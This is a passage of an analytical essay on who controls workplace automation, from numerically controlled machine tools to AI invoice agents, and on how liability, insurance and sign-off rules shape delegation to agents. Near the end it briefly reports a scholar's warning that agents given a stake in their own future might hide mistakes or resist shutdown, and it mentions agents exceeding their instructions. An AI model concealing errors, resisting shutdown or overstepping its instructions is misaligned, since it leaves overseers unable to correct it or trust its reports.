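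The objection is weaker for ordinary metalworking. Noble estimates that machinists could already do more than 90% of the industry's work. Record-playback also became the normal way to program industrial robots, which suggests the idea was workable. Nobody can know whether it would have become good enough for lathes with another $62 million in funding.

### On the shop floor

The evidence for the control argument is better for the period after the machines reached the factories, because managers then had to decide who could program them. Noble cites a 1969 study by Earl Lundgren of seven Midwestern companies, all of which wanted to move as much planning as possible from the shop to the office. At Boeing, a machinist who used to plan whole jobs himself now had a switch on his machine for asking the office's permission to go to the bathroom, and he said he felt as if his brain weren't needed.

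The machines needed more adjustment than managers had expected. Castings were rough, tools wore down and programs contained mistakes, so operators had to change the cutting speed with an override dial. At TRW's plant in Cleveland, operators on every shift turned the dial to 80%. The programmers responded by setting speeds at 120% of what they wanted, so the machines ran at 96% of the intended speed. Managers at another company secretly disconnected the dials, and some firms locked them even though this made the parts worse. The control argument predicts this behavior, although the managers presumably also thought that the operators were working too slowly.

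GE's aircraft-engine plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, put operators of numerically controlled lathes two pay grades below operators of conventional ones, which led to a walkout, high turnover and a lot of scrap. In 1968 it began a "Pilot Program" that gave control back to machinists, who received a bonus for taking over scheduling and other work that foremen normally did. The company ended the program in 1975, over the objections of the union and many of the machinists.

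Noble concludes that GE cared more about its authority than about production. He may be right, and one manager involved said something similar, but the company said the program had missed its goals. The claim that the program paid for itself is Noble's own judgment. The bonus also cost GE money, which was an ordinary reason to want to end it.

In at least one case, workers won back control without any change to the machine. General Motors installed a numerically controlled drill in 1960 and gave its programming to an engineer outside the union. The next year, an arbitrator ruled that programming was a new version of the toolmakers' old planning work and had to stay with them. A machinists' union later studied 22 plants and found that pay, job grades and displacement depended on how strong the local union was and how well it negotiated.

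### Noble's critics and what survives

B. Kuttner, president of a Michigan tool-and-die software firm, objected in a December 1984 letter to The New York Review of Books that the typical user of numerical control was a small job shop, which makes batches of varied parts to order. Most such firms in his trade had fewer than 50 employees, and over half had fewer than ten. He had never seen one adopt the technology successfully without an experienced machinist in charge of it. He thought the machinist's job became more conceptual, because it now included planning the cutting as well as doing it.

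James Fallows, who had reviewed the book, replied that Noble's history was masterful but that Noble overstated his case by implying that automation almost inevitably takes skill away from workers. Fallows also doubted Kuttner's claim that job shops had about 90% of the machines. A 1983 survey found that 60% of the machines were in plants with more than 100 employees, though the smallest plants were catching up.

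Kuttner and Noble could both be right about the shops they knew. The owner of a ten-person shop works next to his machinist and would have to hire someone to staff a separate programming office. A manager at GE already had that office and had spent years fighting a union over the pace of work. The same technology could be used with either machinists or a separate office doing the programming. In 1960 one company introduced a numerical control system designed for programming on the shop floor, but the autoworkers' union doesn't seem to have pressed employers to buy it.

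Firms' adoption of automation can also be explained without a fight over control. *Supplier Relations and Adoption of New Technology*, a study of the US auto industry, looked at suppliers that would have benefited from computer-controlled machine tools but had little commitment from their customers. Adding a year to their contracts would have raised their adoption rate by 30%. Henry Sharpe, who ran a machine-tool company, told Noble that the need for more management roughly canceled out the savings on labor, and that the real hope was to hold less inventory.

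Some evidence also supports the prediction that managers will accept a worse machine for the sake of control. According to a 1985 essay in The New York Review of Books, the tractor maker Caterpillar bought an early integrated manufacturing system in 1971, took four years to get it working, and then found it out of order 60% to 80% of the time for several years. The former machinist Harley Shaiken blamed this sort of complexity on managers who wanted to avoid depending on workers, almost regardless of the consequences, and on engineers who enjoyed a challenge. But Caterpillar may simply have believed the seller's claims about the system.

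Noble's larger claim, that the wish for control decided which technology won, is plausible but unproven, because military needs and money would probably have produced numerical control anyway. His evidence is much better for the smaller claim that managers at many large firms tried to use the new machines to move decisions off the shop floor, sometimes gave up quality to do it, and got only part of the control they wanted.

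### Thomas's four manufacturers

Noble mostly describes a conflict between management and labor. Thomas (1994), in *What Machines Can't Do*, found struggles inside management as well. He interviewed nearly 300 people, including senior executives, engineers, workers and union representatives, at an aircraft company, a computer company, an aluminum company and a carmaker.

Thomas's "power-process perspective" is meant to connect two older views, that technology determines how a firm organizes work and that people in the firm choose technology to suit themselves. He follows each case through three stages, in which people choose between technologies, choose a version of the one they picked, and put it to use. Different groups can have the most power at each stage, so the group that decides what to buy may not decide how to run it. He also considers the firm's history and what each group believes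 good work looks like.

One case from the aircraft company is a flexible machining system, a set of computer-controlled machines that can switch between different parts. Thomas places the choice between technologies before the financial justification, which he discusses under the heading "Finessing the ROI" (return on investment) as part of settling the system's details and pitching it. A return calculated after the choice is partly an argument for something its backers already want.

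The invoice agent illustrates how much its backers can change the projected return by choosing different assumptions. Suppose the agent costs $300,000 to install and lets the firm drop 2,500 reviews a month, saving $10,000. Over two years the firm gets back $240,000, a 20% loss. If the backers assume the agent will last three years, the firm gets back $360,000, a 20% gain. If they instead keep the two years but assume the agent will pay 5,000 invoices a month without review, the gain is 60%. Neither of these gains accounts for the mistakes the clerks would have caught. Once the board approves the last version, the investment case depends on the higher payment limit, so questioning the limit also means questioning the investment.

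The aircraft company's other cases include machine tools that workers could program on the shop floor, the arrangement that Noble thought most managers had rejected. Thomas describes the aluminum company's experience as collaborative and the carmaker's as a contest over the content of the technology. His study covers only four firms, all of them successful, so it can't show how often politics leads to a bad choice. It does show that "management" is too broad a label for whoever gains control.

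### What the accountants counted

Rules for approving investments can shape a design even if nobody is trying to take control. *Organizational politics, strategic change and the evaluation of CAD* (1996) looked at how British manufacturers adopted computer-aided design (CAD), which replaced drawing boards with software. At first, junior engineers proposed it one department at a time, without senior managers' involvement, and their proposals had to pass a conventional cost-benefit test. Cost accountants set success criteria that limited what the engineers could buy and how well they could use it. CAD later spread throughout the industry, and firms evaluated it differently as their markets and internal interests changed.

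A test of this kind probably favors projects that promise to save labor. An accountant can look up what a draftsman earns but can only guess at the value of catching a design error before production, so an engineer who wants the software has good reason to promise fewer draftsmen. He may not want to weaken the drawing office, and might even work in it, but it will shrink if the accountants hold him to his promise.

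In a 1984 interview with the Multinational Monitor, Noble cited a study which found that direct labor made up about 10% of the cost of metalworking, while 80% of engineering effort went into reducing that labor. He took the mismatch as a sign that something besides cost explained the effort. The explanation could be the wish for control, but it could also be an accounting system in which hours of direct labor are the easiest thing to measure.

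The two explanations suggest different remedies. A firm whose approval rules are the problem could start counting errors prevented and delays avoided, but managers who want control will find another reason for the same design. In *Power, Knowledge and Social Process in Technology Analysis*, another study of computer-aided design and manufacturing, Harris (1997) warns against explaining everything by power and treats learning as part of the process too. An engineer may back the wrong system because they don't yet know what it is good for.

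### The same scanner in two hospitals

If a machine's design settled who controlled the work, two similar workplaces with the same machine should end up with similar divisions of authority. *Technology as an occasion for structuring* (Barley, 1986) studied two radiology departments as they started using the same kind of CT scanner. Radiologists, who are doctors, had always been in charge of the technologists who ran the equipment, but some technologists understood the new scanner better than the doctors did.

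At the hospital Barley called Suburban, technologists who already knew the scanner worked with radiologists who often didn't, and the technologists made more and more of the routine decisions themselves. At the other hospital, Urban, the radiologists usually had the experience. They gave directions, the technologists got used to asking for them, and the radiologists kept much more of the authority.

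Two hospitals are a small sample, and differences in staff skills could also explain the different results. But Hunter (2010) reanalyzes the case in *Same technology, different outcome?* and counts it as the first of several studies in which similar organizations got very different results from one technology. With AI agents, it may therefore matter a lot who learns to use them first. A clerk who has spent three months correcting an agent will know things that her manager has to ask her about.

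### Who would control an invoice agent

Accounting software is a closer precedent for agents than a lathe. In *Power, Politics and MIS Implementation*, Markus (1980) studied resistance to management information systems. One was a financial system that processed the same transactions as before but let accountants at headquarters look directly at the divisions' records. The divisional accountants, who had previously decided what to pass on, resisted it. Markus argued that neither technical faults nor a lack of consultation could fully explain their resistance.

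An invoice agent has controls similar to the ones people fought over on the shop floor.

| Control | Numerically controlled machine | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the instructions | Office programmers, or machinists in many small shops | A central AI team, the accounts-payable manager or the clerks |
| Seeing the record | Managers, who compared output with the tape's running time | Whoever has access to the logs |
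| Overriding | Operators, unless managers locked the dial | Clerks, or administrators only |

Whoever writes the agent's permissions can fix a problem without asking anyone. Suppose a group of suppliers changes its invoice layout, and the agent starts getting 30% of their 200 monthly invoices wrong, with each mistake costing $1,000. If the clerks go back to reviewing those invoices and catch 60% of the errors, the firm saves about $35,200 a month after review costs. If they have to wait a week for the central team to change the rule, the delay costs the firm about $8,800.

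The firm also has a good reason to keep permissions away from the clerks. Someone who can add a supplier and raise the payment limit can pay herself, and auditors insisted on splitting such powers long before AI. To give clerks some control without that risk, the firm could let them tighten the agent's limits at any time but require a second person to loosen them.

Access to the agent's logs can determine who gets blamed. If a payment goes wrong and only the AI team can see what the agent did, the manager has to accept the team's account of whether the agent misread the invoice or a clerk approved it carelessly. Logs can also record how often each clerk corrects the agent and how long she takes. The machinists' managers similarly used the tape's running time to set pay. A clerk who knows she is being measured may approve a doubtful invoice to keep her numbers up.

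The firm can also use a clerk's corrections to improve the agent. A GE machinist complained to Noble that the company had learned from the workers how to run its lathes, then ended their program and kept the gains. Clerks who expect the same treatment could withhold their best corrections.

A right to override gives people little control if using it is awkward. A clerk who can stop a payment with one click will do so when she has doubts. If she has to write a justification that her manager reads, she may stop only the most doubtful payments, and the agent gains real authority over the rest, though its formal permissions are the same. TRW's operators were in the opposite position, since they had no right to set the speed but could reach the dial that controlled it.

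The control argument helps explain who sets an agent's payment limit and who has to ask for exceptions, but it doesn't predict whether a firm will give the agent a lot of autonomy or a little. A central team that wants more influence might raise the limit, because its rules govern every payment the clerks don't approve. But it might equally keep the limit low and require every exception to go through its own office.

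### Where the comparison with machine tools fails

A firm can change an agent's permissions in minutes, while a factory that bought the wrong machine tool might be stuck with it for years. A bad decision about who controls an agent therefore needn't last, and the initial design matters less than the right to change the settings later. This may make the politics harder to see, because a dispute that once required a new machine or an arbitrator can now end with someone editing a configuration file.

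The changes a firm makes around the agent are harder to reverse than the agent's settings. If the firm has laid off its clerks, lowering the payment limit to zero leaves it with 10,000 invoices a month and nobody to check them. It has also lost the clerks' knowledge of which suppliers sent odd invoices. A manager who wants to keep a high limit permanently can do more by moving the clerks to other departments than by arguing about the setting.

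Agents are also easier to instruct than numerically controlled machine tools were. The standard programming language for those tools at first needed professional mathematicians, which gave firms a respectable reason to put the programming in an office. A clerk can tell an agent in plain English to send her any invoice with a new bank account. If a firm doesn't let her give such instructions, it will need a different reason, such as fraud prevention or consistency across departments.

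Two other differences leave everyone inside the firm with less control. A machine-tool builder couldn't alter a lathe it had already sold, but a vendor can replace the model behind an agent or change a default setting, as Anthropic did for many Claude Code users in August. A numerically controlled machine also followed its tape exactly, so the programmer's decisions determined what it did, whereas an agent works out many of the steps itself. In Anthropic's study of coding sessions, people made only about 20% of the decisions about how to do the work. The team that writes the permissions therefore has much more control over what the agent can access than over what it does with that access.

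Barley's method would be a good way to test how much of the older argument still applies. A researcher could find two accounts-payable departments with the same agent and similar invoices, one where the clerks can change the review rules and one where only a central team can, and follow both for a year. If the control argument is right, the limits on the agent should shift toward what suits the group that controls the rules, even if the agent's error rate is the same in both departments. If the limits end up about equal, it probably doesn't matter much who sets them.

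## Whether liability slows delegation or moves the blame

Which payments a company lets the invoice agent make should also depend on who bears the loss when one goes wrong. If the company must cover the loss from every mistake, it has reason to extend the agent's authority carefully and keep any human check that is worth its cost. In *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, DeBardeleben (2026) accepts that organizations decide how much authority a system gets and that liability can make them more careful in deciding.

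The opposing view is that liability changes who gets blamed more than it changes what the agent is allowed to do, because a liable firm often doesn't bear the loss. It may recover the money from a vendor or an insurer, discipline an employee, or never hear from the customer it harmed.

Liability could slow a firm's delegation to AI agents or move the blame for their mistakes, depending on how law, contracts and insurance divide the cost of those mistakes.

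### One bad payment and five parties

Suppose the company also pays a small customer's bills from an account the customer has funded. The agent accepts a forged notice of new bank details and sends $60,000 of the customer's money to a fraudster.

The customer bears the whole $60,000 loss at first. If she notices it and the company is liable, the company repays her. The company then turns to the agent's vendor, which agreed in its contract to cover half of any loss the agent causes, up to the $12,000 a year that the company pays for the software. The vendor therefore pays $12,000, leaving the company with $48,000. The company's insurer pays everything above a $10,000 deductible, unless the policy excludes mistakes made by AI.

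| Who ends up paying | Insurer covers the loss | Policy excludes AI mistakes | Customer never claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | $0 | $0 | $60,000 |
| Vendor | $12,000 | $12,000 | $0 |
| Insurer | $38,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Company | $10,000 | $48,000 | $0 |
| Employee | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The employee pays nothing in any of these cases, but she may still lose a bonus or her job. She could be the manager who raised the payment limit or a clerk whose name is on the approval. The company might discipline her even if the insurer covers most of the loss, because it has to tell the customer and the board what it did about the mistake.

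The same agent with the same payment limit has cost the company nothing, $10,000 or $48,000. A finance director who expects to lose nothing has much less reason to pay for clerks than one who expects to lose $48,000.

### When the vendor covers half the loss

The break-even rule shows how much this matters. Let *k* be the share of each loss that someone outside the firm pays. The firm now gains from keeping the check only if

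(1 − *k*) × *p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

With the usual numbers, the clerk's review costs $4 per invoice and prevents an average of $6 in losses. If the vendor covers half of every loss, the review saves the company only $3, so the company drops it. It would do the same whenever the vendor's share, *k*, is above one third. It would also raise the agent's payment limit from about $667 to $1,333, which previously only the manager with half the blame wanted. If she still answers for half of the firm's losses, she compares the $4 review with $1.50 in prevented losses and would like a limit of about $2,667.

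The company gains $1 on each invoice, while the vendor pays $3 more. On 10,000 invoices a month, the two together lose $20,000.

A vendor that understands this won't offer such terms for long. It could charge $3 more for each invoice the agent pays without review, so the company would again face the full $6 and keep its clerks. Or it could cover losses only if a person approved the payment. If the company then dropped the review, it would lose cover for the mistakes clerks miss as well as for those they catch, so it might keep the review even if it were worth somewhat less than $4.

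The promise to pay could also make the agent better. The vendor controls most of what determines the agent's error rate, and a vendor that pays for half the errors has a reason to reduce them. If it cuts the error rate from 1% to 0.5%, the review prevents only $3 of losses for everyone combined, and dropping the review is the right decision. An indemnified firm that drops a check has therefore not necessarily become careless.

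### Caps, deductibles and exclusions

A cap on the vendor's liability can restore the company's caution. Suppose the vendor covers half the cost of the agent's errors, up to $12,000 a year. The errors cost $100,000 a month without the review and $40,000 with it, so the vendor reaches its cap within the first month either way. Its payment is in effect a fixed discount, and the company bears the cost of all further errors. Since each review costs $4 and prevents an average of $6 in errors, the company keeps its clerks.

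A contract can also leave the whole loss with the customer. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan makes the client bear the losses an AI agent causes. Under such terms, *k* is zero for the vendor, and a client that knows the terms has a strong reason to check the agent's work. The bank has less reason to prevent errors, though it still wants to keep the client.

Insurance can weaken a company's reason to check for rare large errors, but not for frequent small ones. A $1,000 mistake is below the $10,000 deductible, so the insurer pays nothing and the company's decision doesn't change. But in the earlier example of a $600,000 fraud that affects one invoice in 100,000, the company would lose only the deductible, or an average of $0.10 per invoice. It would therefore drop a $4 review that prevents an average of $6 in losses per invoice. If the insurer then excludes AI mistakes from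 the policy, the company bears the full $6 and the review is worth keeping.

The person who sets the agent's limit may not know about the exclusion. Firms usually renew insurance once a year through a treasury or legal department, while the manager of accounts payable can change a limit at any time. The company could go for months giving the agent a limit suited to an insured firm while bearing any losses the agent causes itself.

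In *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), the law firm Reed Smith advises companies to review their contracts and insurance together. It recommends checking who must pay whom under supplier and software agreements, who is responsible for safety updates, and whether the company can get the information it would need to defend a claim. It also recommends checking product liability, cyber and technology insurance policies for exclusions and for conditions about promises to cover another party's losses.

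Insurers might also refuse to cover a risk they can't measure. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that holding deployers liable regardless of fault could deter them from using agents at all if they have no practical way to manage or insure the exposure. On this account, liability would slow delegation, but it would also prevent some that was worthwhile.

### Air Canada's chatbot

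The best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for its AI concerns a chatbot rather than an agent. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced fares for people traveling after a death in the family. It wrongly replied that customers could apply within 90 days of buying a ticket. Another page, which the chatbot linked to, said they could not apply after traveling.

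In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. British Columbia's small-claims tribunal, the Civil Resolution Tribunal, called this "a remarkable submission." It ruled that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and that customers had no reason to double-check one page against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

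A small-claims decision doesn't bind other courts, though Blycha and colleagues cited it in November 2026 as authority on a deployer's responsibility. The decision also left two possible defenses for a better-prepared company. Air Canada said its contract terms protected it but never produced the relevant ones, so the tribunal didn't have to decide whether they would have worked. And Moffatt won because the airline had failed to take reasonable care over the chatbot's accuracy, so an airline that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have won.

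A standard of reasonable care can lead a company to keep a human check after it stops being worth its cost. Suppose the invoice agent pays with customers' money, and a court would treat the clerk's review as reasonable care. As long as the company keeps the review, it isn't liable even for the errors the clerk misses. Each $4 review then saves it an average of $10 in claims. The company will keep paying for the review until the agent errs on fewer than one invoice in 250, although the review stops being worth its cost at one in 150. The company also has little reason to care whether the clerk catches 60% of errors or 10%, unless the court looks closely at how she works.

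The size of the award suggests why a ruling like this may not change much. Suppose a person could check each of the chatbot's answers for C$4 and catch 60% of the wrong ones. If every wrong answer cost the airline C$812, checking would be worth it whenever more than about 0.8% of answers were wrong. But Moffatt waited 15 months for a decision, and most customers would give up. If only one in ten customers who got a wrong answer made a claim, checking would be worth it only if more than about 8% of answers were wrong.

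### Workday and the applicants it screened

The vendor can face claims too. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screened applicants with Workday's software. All rejected him, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday but not the employers. US law against job discrimination covers an employer's "agent", in the legal sense of someone who acts on another's behalf, and Mobley argued that Workday was one.

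In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the plaintiff's claims of intentional discrimination against Workday but let other claims proceed, which allege that its software disadvantaged certain groups regardless of intent. According to *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026), the key finding was that the software took part in decisions by recommending some candidates and rejecting others, rather than applying the employers' criteria by rote.

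Mobley's case has grown since then. In May 2025 Lin provisionally let older applicants across the country join the age-discrimination claim. Workday had processed about 1.1 billion applications in the period it covers. In June 2026 she let claims under California law and a disability claim go ahead but dismissed one on behalf of Asian American applicants, as Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports. The disability claim is that the software screened people out using signs such as gaps in employment history. In July she refused to let Workday appeal early, according to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026). The two sides were still gathering evidence, and no court had decided whether the software discriminated. Workday says the claims are false.

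An agent normally works under the control of whoever appointed it, which makes it harder to call Workday an agent of employers who can't see how its software ranks people. Chang answers that the law requires only a right to control the agent, even if the employer never uses it. Employers can still reconfigure the software, audit its results, overrule it or cancel the contract. He would exempt vendors that only supply a tool, such as a database with no scoring.

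If courts draw the line where Chang does, vendors will share more of the liability as their software takes over more of the decision. That would give them a reason to make better software, but also to insist that the customer decides. Workday says its tools don't make hiring decisions "in California or anywhere else." A vendor of invoice agents could protect itself the same way by selling "recommendations" and having the customer approve each one, even if customers always do.

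The employers' incentives are less clear. If applicants can recover damages from Workday, an employer may expect to pay less itself, like the company whose vendor covers half its losses. But the employer is still subject to the same laws, and Workday would probably raise its prices after a large enough judgment.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, addresses the kind of argument Air Canada made. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, anyone who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly caused harm can't defend themselves by claiming that the AI caused it autonomously. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, called it a "simple but powerful guardrail" in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025).

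AB 316 still allows most other defenses. A company can argue that its agent didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly at fault. If the invoice agent pays a fraudster, the company can't blame the agent, but it can blame the vendor for a bad update or the customer for ignoring a warning. The vendor can blame the company for setting the limit too high. The law keeps responsibility with people and organizations but doesn't specify how they share it.

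The defense that a harm was unforeseeable may be weaker than it seems. Blycha and colleagues argue that liability generally depends on whether a company could foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it would come about. After several publicized cases of agents exceeding their instructions, a company would have trouble claiming that it never imagined this could happen. They also point to California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on November 16, 2026, which will test how adequate an AI developer's own safeguards have to be.

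AB 316 probably changes less than its wording suggests. Air Canada lost its case without any such law, so companies may never have had much chance of blaming their AI.

### The EU's new product rules

The main change in the European Union is *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products whether or not they were careless, and counts software as a product. It covers products that go on the market or into use on or after December 9, 2026.

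The directive allows much less room for passing losses to the injured person. A contract can't limit her claim. If several companies are liable, she can recover the full amount from any one of them, and they divide it among themselves afterwards. A third party's mistake doesn't reduce what a vendor owes her, though her own fault may. When software is too complex for her to prove what went wrong, a court can presume a defect if she shows that one is likely. It can also presume a defect if the company fails to hand over relevant evidence, which makes complete logs of an agent's actions more valuable to the company that keeps them.

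Under the directive, a company that uses an agent may count as its manufacturer. The definition includes a business that develops a product for its own use or sells someone else's under its own brand. It also includes a company that substantially changes an agent outside the vendor's control in a way that raises the risk. A vendor remains responsible for defects its software updates introduce, which matters for agents whose models can change overnight.

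But the invoice agent's mistakes would mostly fall outside these rules. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data, with exceptions for property and data used for work. Money sent to a fraudster isn't covered. A customer might have a claim if an agent wiped their family photos while clearing storage, but a company whose agent emptied its bank account would not. The company might still sue its vendor under their contract, where the terms on caps and shared losses apply in full.

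The EU's 27 member states must also write the directive into national law, and injured people generally can't rely on it against a private company until their country does so. In late summer, Reed Smith found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished and 12 others had drafts. On December 4, Januschewsky (2026), an Austrian business owner about to release his own software, wrote in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Austria's government still hadn't sent a bill to parliament.

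The European Commission had proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed a member of the European Parliament about the gaps this left and the difficulty of assigning responsibility among the companies that build and use an AI. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the parliament's centrist parties were split in October over whether to bring such rules back.

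### Signs of an effect on delegation

These laws and rulings show who may have to pay, but not whether firms give their agents less autonomy as a result. The papers proposing new liability rules don't show this either. DeBardeleben's argument is conceptual, and Blycha and colleagues list empirical testing among their open questions.

The threat of liability hasn't kept most US employers from using AI in hiring. More than three years after Mobley sued, Claims Journal cites surveys in which over 80% of US employers, and nearly all of the largest ones, use such tools. This is only rough evidence of how liability affects delegation, because employers may not have felt much of a threat. There have been few lawsuits, partly because applicants often don't know that software screened them. Some employers may also have kept the software but added a human reviewer because of the case.

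Microsoft developers held back on tasks for which they felt accountable, which is more direct evidence that consequences make people careful. But they felt personally accountable, and a company's liability might not have the same effect on an employee who never hears about the claim against the company.

### From the firm to the person who sets the limit

When a court holds a company liable, the company still decides who inside it bears the loss. Suppose a new law doubles the cost of each uncaught error to $2,000, so that the clerk's review, which costs $4 per invoice, prevents $12 of losses. If the accounts-payable manager gets full credit for savings but is charged for only a quarter of any loss, dropping the review saves her $4 and costs her $3. She drops it, and the company loses a net $8 per invoice. If the law had stayed the same and the company had charged her for the whole $6 loss,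 she would have kept the review. Doubling the company's liability can therefore do less to preserve review than changing how the company divides losses internally.

The simplest way to change this is to charge losses to the budget of the manager who sets the permissions. This doesn't work very well for rare, large losses. A $600,000 fraud would wipe out her budget, so the company would probably forgive most of the loss, and she would know that in advance.

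A regular charge would be more practical. The company could bill her department $6 for each invoice the agent pays without review and set the money aside for losses, much as an insurer would. She would see both the charge and the saving in the first month, and would pay for clerks to review the invoices. If the error rate fell to one in 1,000, the charge would fall to $0.60 and she would drop the review, as the company would want. But somebody has to estimate the error rate, and a manager who wants a higher limit will argue for a low estimate.

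Companies can also name an owner for each agent's risks. The EU's code of practice for developers of the most capable AI models takes this approach. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that developers must assign responsibility for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance. They must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. The code doesn't cover companies that merely use agents, but they would do well to copy the requirement to provide resources. If a manager owns the invoice agent's risks but can't lower its limit or hire a clerk, the company has only decided in advance whom to blame.

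The law can also hold individuals liable, mostly senior ones. Directors must take reasonable steps to inform themselves about the company's affairs and maintain systems that report serious risks to the board. Blycha and colleagues argue that these duties extend to agents that employees use without approval, so a director who didn't know about such agents might still be at fault. This could lead a board to ask for an inventory of the company's agents, which many firms lack. It could also make directors as cautious as the risk officer who wanted a payment limit of $67.

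### Proposals for dividing responsibility

DeBardeleben contrasts an employee with an AI agent. An employee knows before she acts that misusing her authority could get her fired. An agent has no job to lose, so the consequences fall on the people and organizations around it. Liability can affect what the agent does only through the controls those people put in place beforehand; otherwise, he writes, it matters mainly after the damage is done.

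His remedy is to keep the process that proposes an action from being its only approver and auditor, and to apply stricter controls to actions that do more harm or are harder to undo. For the invoice agent, separate software might compare new bank details with the supplier's records before a large payment. The proposal is sensible but leaves open who should pay for the second system, and the company and its vendor are likely to argue about that.

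Blycha and colleagues want a public register that ties every agent to a legally responsible person or company, with machine-readable rules that software checks each time the agent acts. They call the lack of such a link today the "legal attribution gap." The gap matters most when agents from several companies work together. If the customer's purchasing agent, the company's invoice agent and a bank's fraud agent all handled the $60,000 payment, each firm could plausibly blame the other two. A register would identify the three firms, but a court would still have to divide the loss among them.

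Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, propose certification, mainly for agents that use a person's accounts on online platforms. A platform couldn't refuse a certified agent just for being automated, but it could block one that failed standards for security, record-keeping and the user's ability to withdraw permission. In their model, agent providers underinvest in safety if users can delegate freely, because some of the harm falls on others. Unlike liability, certification can keep an unsafe agent out before it causes a loss. A company would also find it harder to shift the consequences to someone else, because an insurer can reimburse it for a bad payment but can't make a bank accept its agent. The simulations are only illustrative, and somebody would still have to set the standard.

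A more radical proposal would make AI agents answer for their own mistakes. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) agree that the law should connect each AI's actions to a person, but doubt this will be enough once agents run for long periods with little supervision. They suggest an "algorithmic corporation," or A-corp, which people would own and AIs would run. It could own property, sign contracts and be sued. Since AIs need money and computing power to pursue almost any goal, the AIs in charge would have a reason to avoid paying damages.

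DeBardeleben warns that this kind of incentive could give agents a lasting interest in their own future, which most current systems lack, and that an agent with such an interest might hide its mistakes or resist being shut down. Arbel and colleagues reply, in effect, that competent agents already pursue goals that differ from their owners', so the law needs some way to influence the agents directly.

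An A-corp could also become another way to pass on losses. Its owners might be liable for harm they could reasonably have prevented, but suppose they otherwise risked only their investment, as shareholders usually do. A company that put its invoice agent in an A-corp with $50,000 would then lose at most that amount in a $600,000 fraud. At one such fraud per 100,000 invoices, its average loss would fall from $6 to $0.50 per invoice, so it would stop paying $4 for the review. To prevent this, the law could require each A-corp to hold enough money or insurance to cover the damage its agent might do.

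## Whether the person who signs off still checks the work

A company that wants the savings from an agent but fears liability for its mistakes can let the agent do everything except the last step. For example, an agent compares an invoice with the order and recommends payment, and a clerk approves the payment. Executives get most of the speed, the risk officer gets a control to show examiners, and the lawyers get a named person who authorized each payment.

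They all get what they wanted when the firm adopts the rule, even if the clerk never catches a mistake. The risk officer has some reason to find out how many she catches, because he shares the blame for fraud. But if he found that she catches few, he would lose the control he bargained for.

### Five documents with planted errors

Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, and 857 of them returned about a week later for an experiment. Each had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with planted errors. HR managers got job descriptions and finance managers got budgets. The researchers told one group that they had drafted the documents with an AI tool, another that an AI employee named ALEX-3 had drafted them, and a third that a human employee named Alex had. The documents were the same across the three groups.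 The researchers analyzed the 813 managers who passed an attention check.

On average, the label had no detectable effect on any of the main outcomes. Managers in the AI-tool group who submitted a review found about 41% of the errors, and the other two groups found a similar share.

The label did matter among the 23% of surveyed managers whose firms already list AI agents on their organization charts. When the AI was called an "AI employee" rather than an "AI tool," these managers found about 30% of the errors instead of 37%. Their accuracy score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that were correct, was 16% lower. Requests for another reviewer rose from 50% to about 72%. When dividing 100 points of responsibility for the documents, the managers gave about nine fewer points to themselves and eight more to the AI.

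These details come from a March draft that Wiles and colleagues marked as preliminary. The version they published in July has the same 23% and 16% figures, according to HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*.

Wiles told HRD that people who make a mistake in a spreadsheet blame themselves, but that if they named the spreadsheet Steve, they might come to believe Steve had made the mistake. Krass reports in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* that one manager's firm has an agent named Kevin, and that when something goes wrong, people there ask why Kevin made a mistake.

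Wiles sees the extra requests for review as managers passing the job to someone else, but asking may also have been good judgment. The experiment rewarded managers for asking if they had found fewer than half of the errors and penalized them for asking if they had found more, so managers who found about 30% were usually right to ask. In these firms, the AI-employee label also made managers' requests match their performance more closely. But a second reviewer costs money and might not find any more errors than the first.

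### How far to trust the subgroup

If 23% of the 813 managers came from firms with agents on the chart, only about 60 managers from those firms saw each label. The label's effect on accuracy differed by 8.4 percentage points between these managers and the rest. Chance would produce a difference that large about 3% of the time, which is not strong evidence given that the researchers tested several outcomes. The evidence is stronger for extra review, where the figure is about 0.4%, and weaker for managers' own responsibility, where it is about 6%.

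Outsiders can't tell whether the researchers had planned to look at this subgroup. Bedard (2026), in *AI Framing and Review Behavior*, registered the experiment before it began, but the full analysis plan isn't public. The public part of the registration names three characteristics for balancing the groups, and a listing on the organization chart isn't one of them.

Wiles and colleagues also split the managers by their own use of AI, by firm size and by whether they worked in technology, and none of these splits produced the same pattern. The human-employee label didn't lower accuracy in the subgroup, so the effect isn't just a result of reviewing a subordinate's work. But the label wasn't the only difference between the conditions. In the descriptions, managers had "recently started using" the AI tool, while ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months. Some managers may have checked ALEX-3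 less because it seemed to have a track record.

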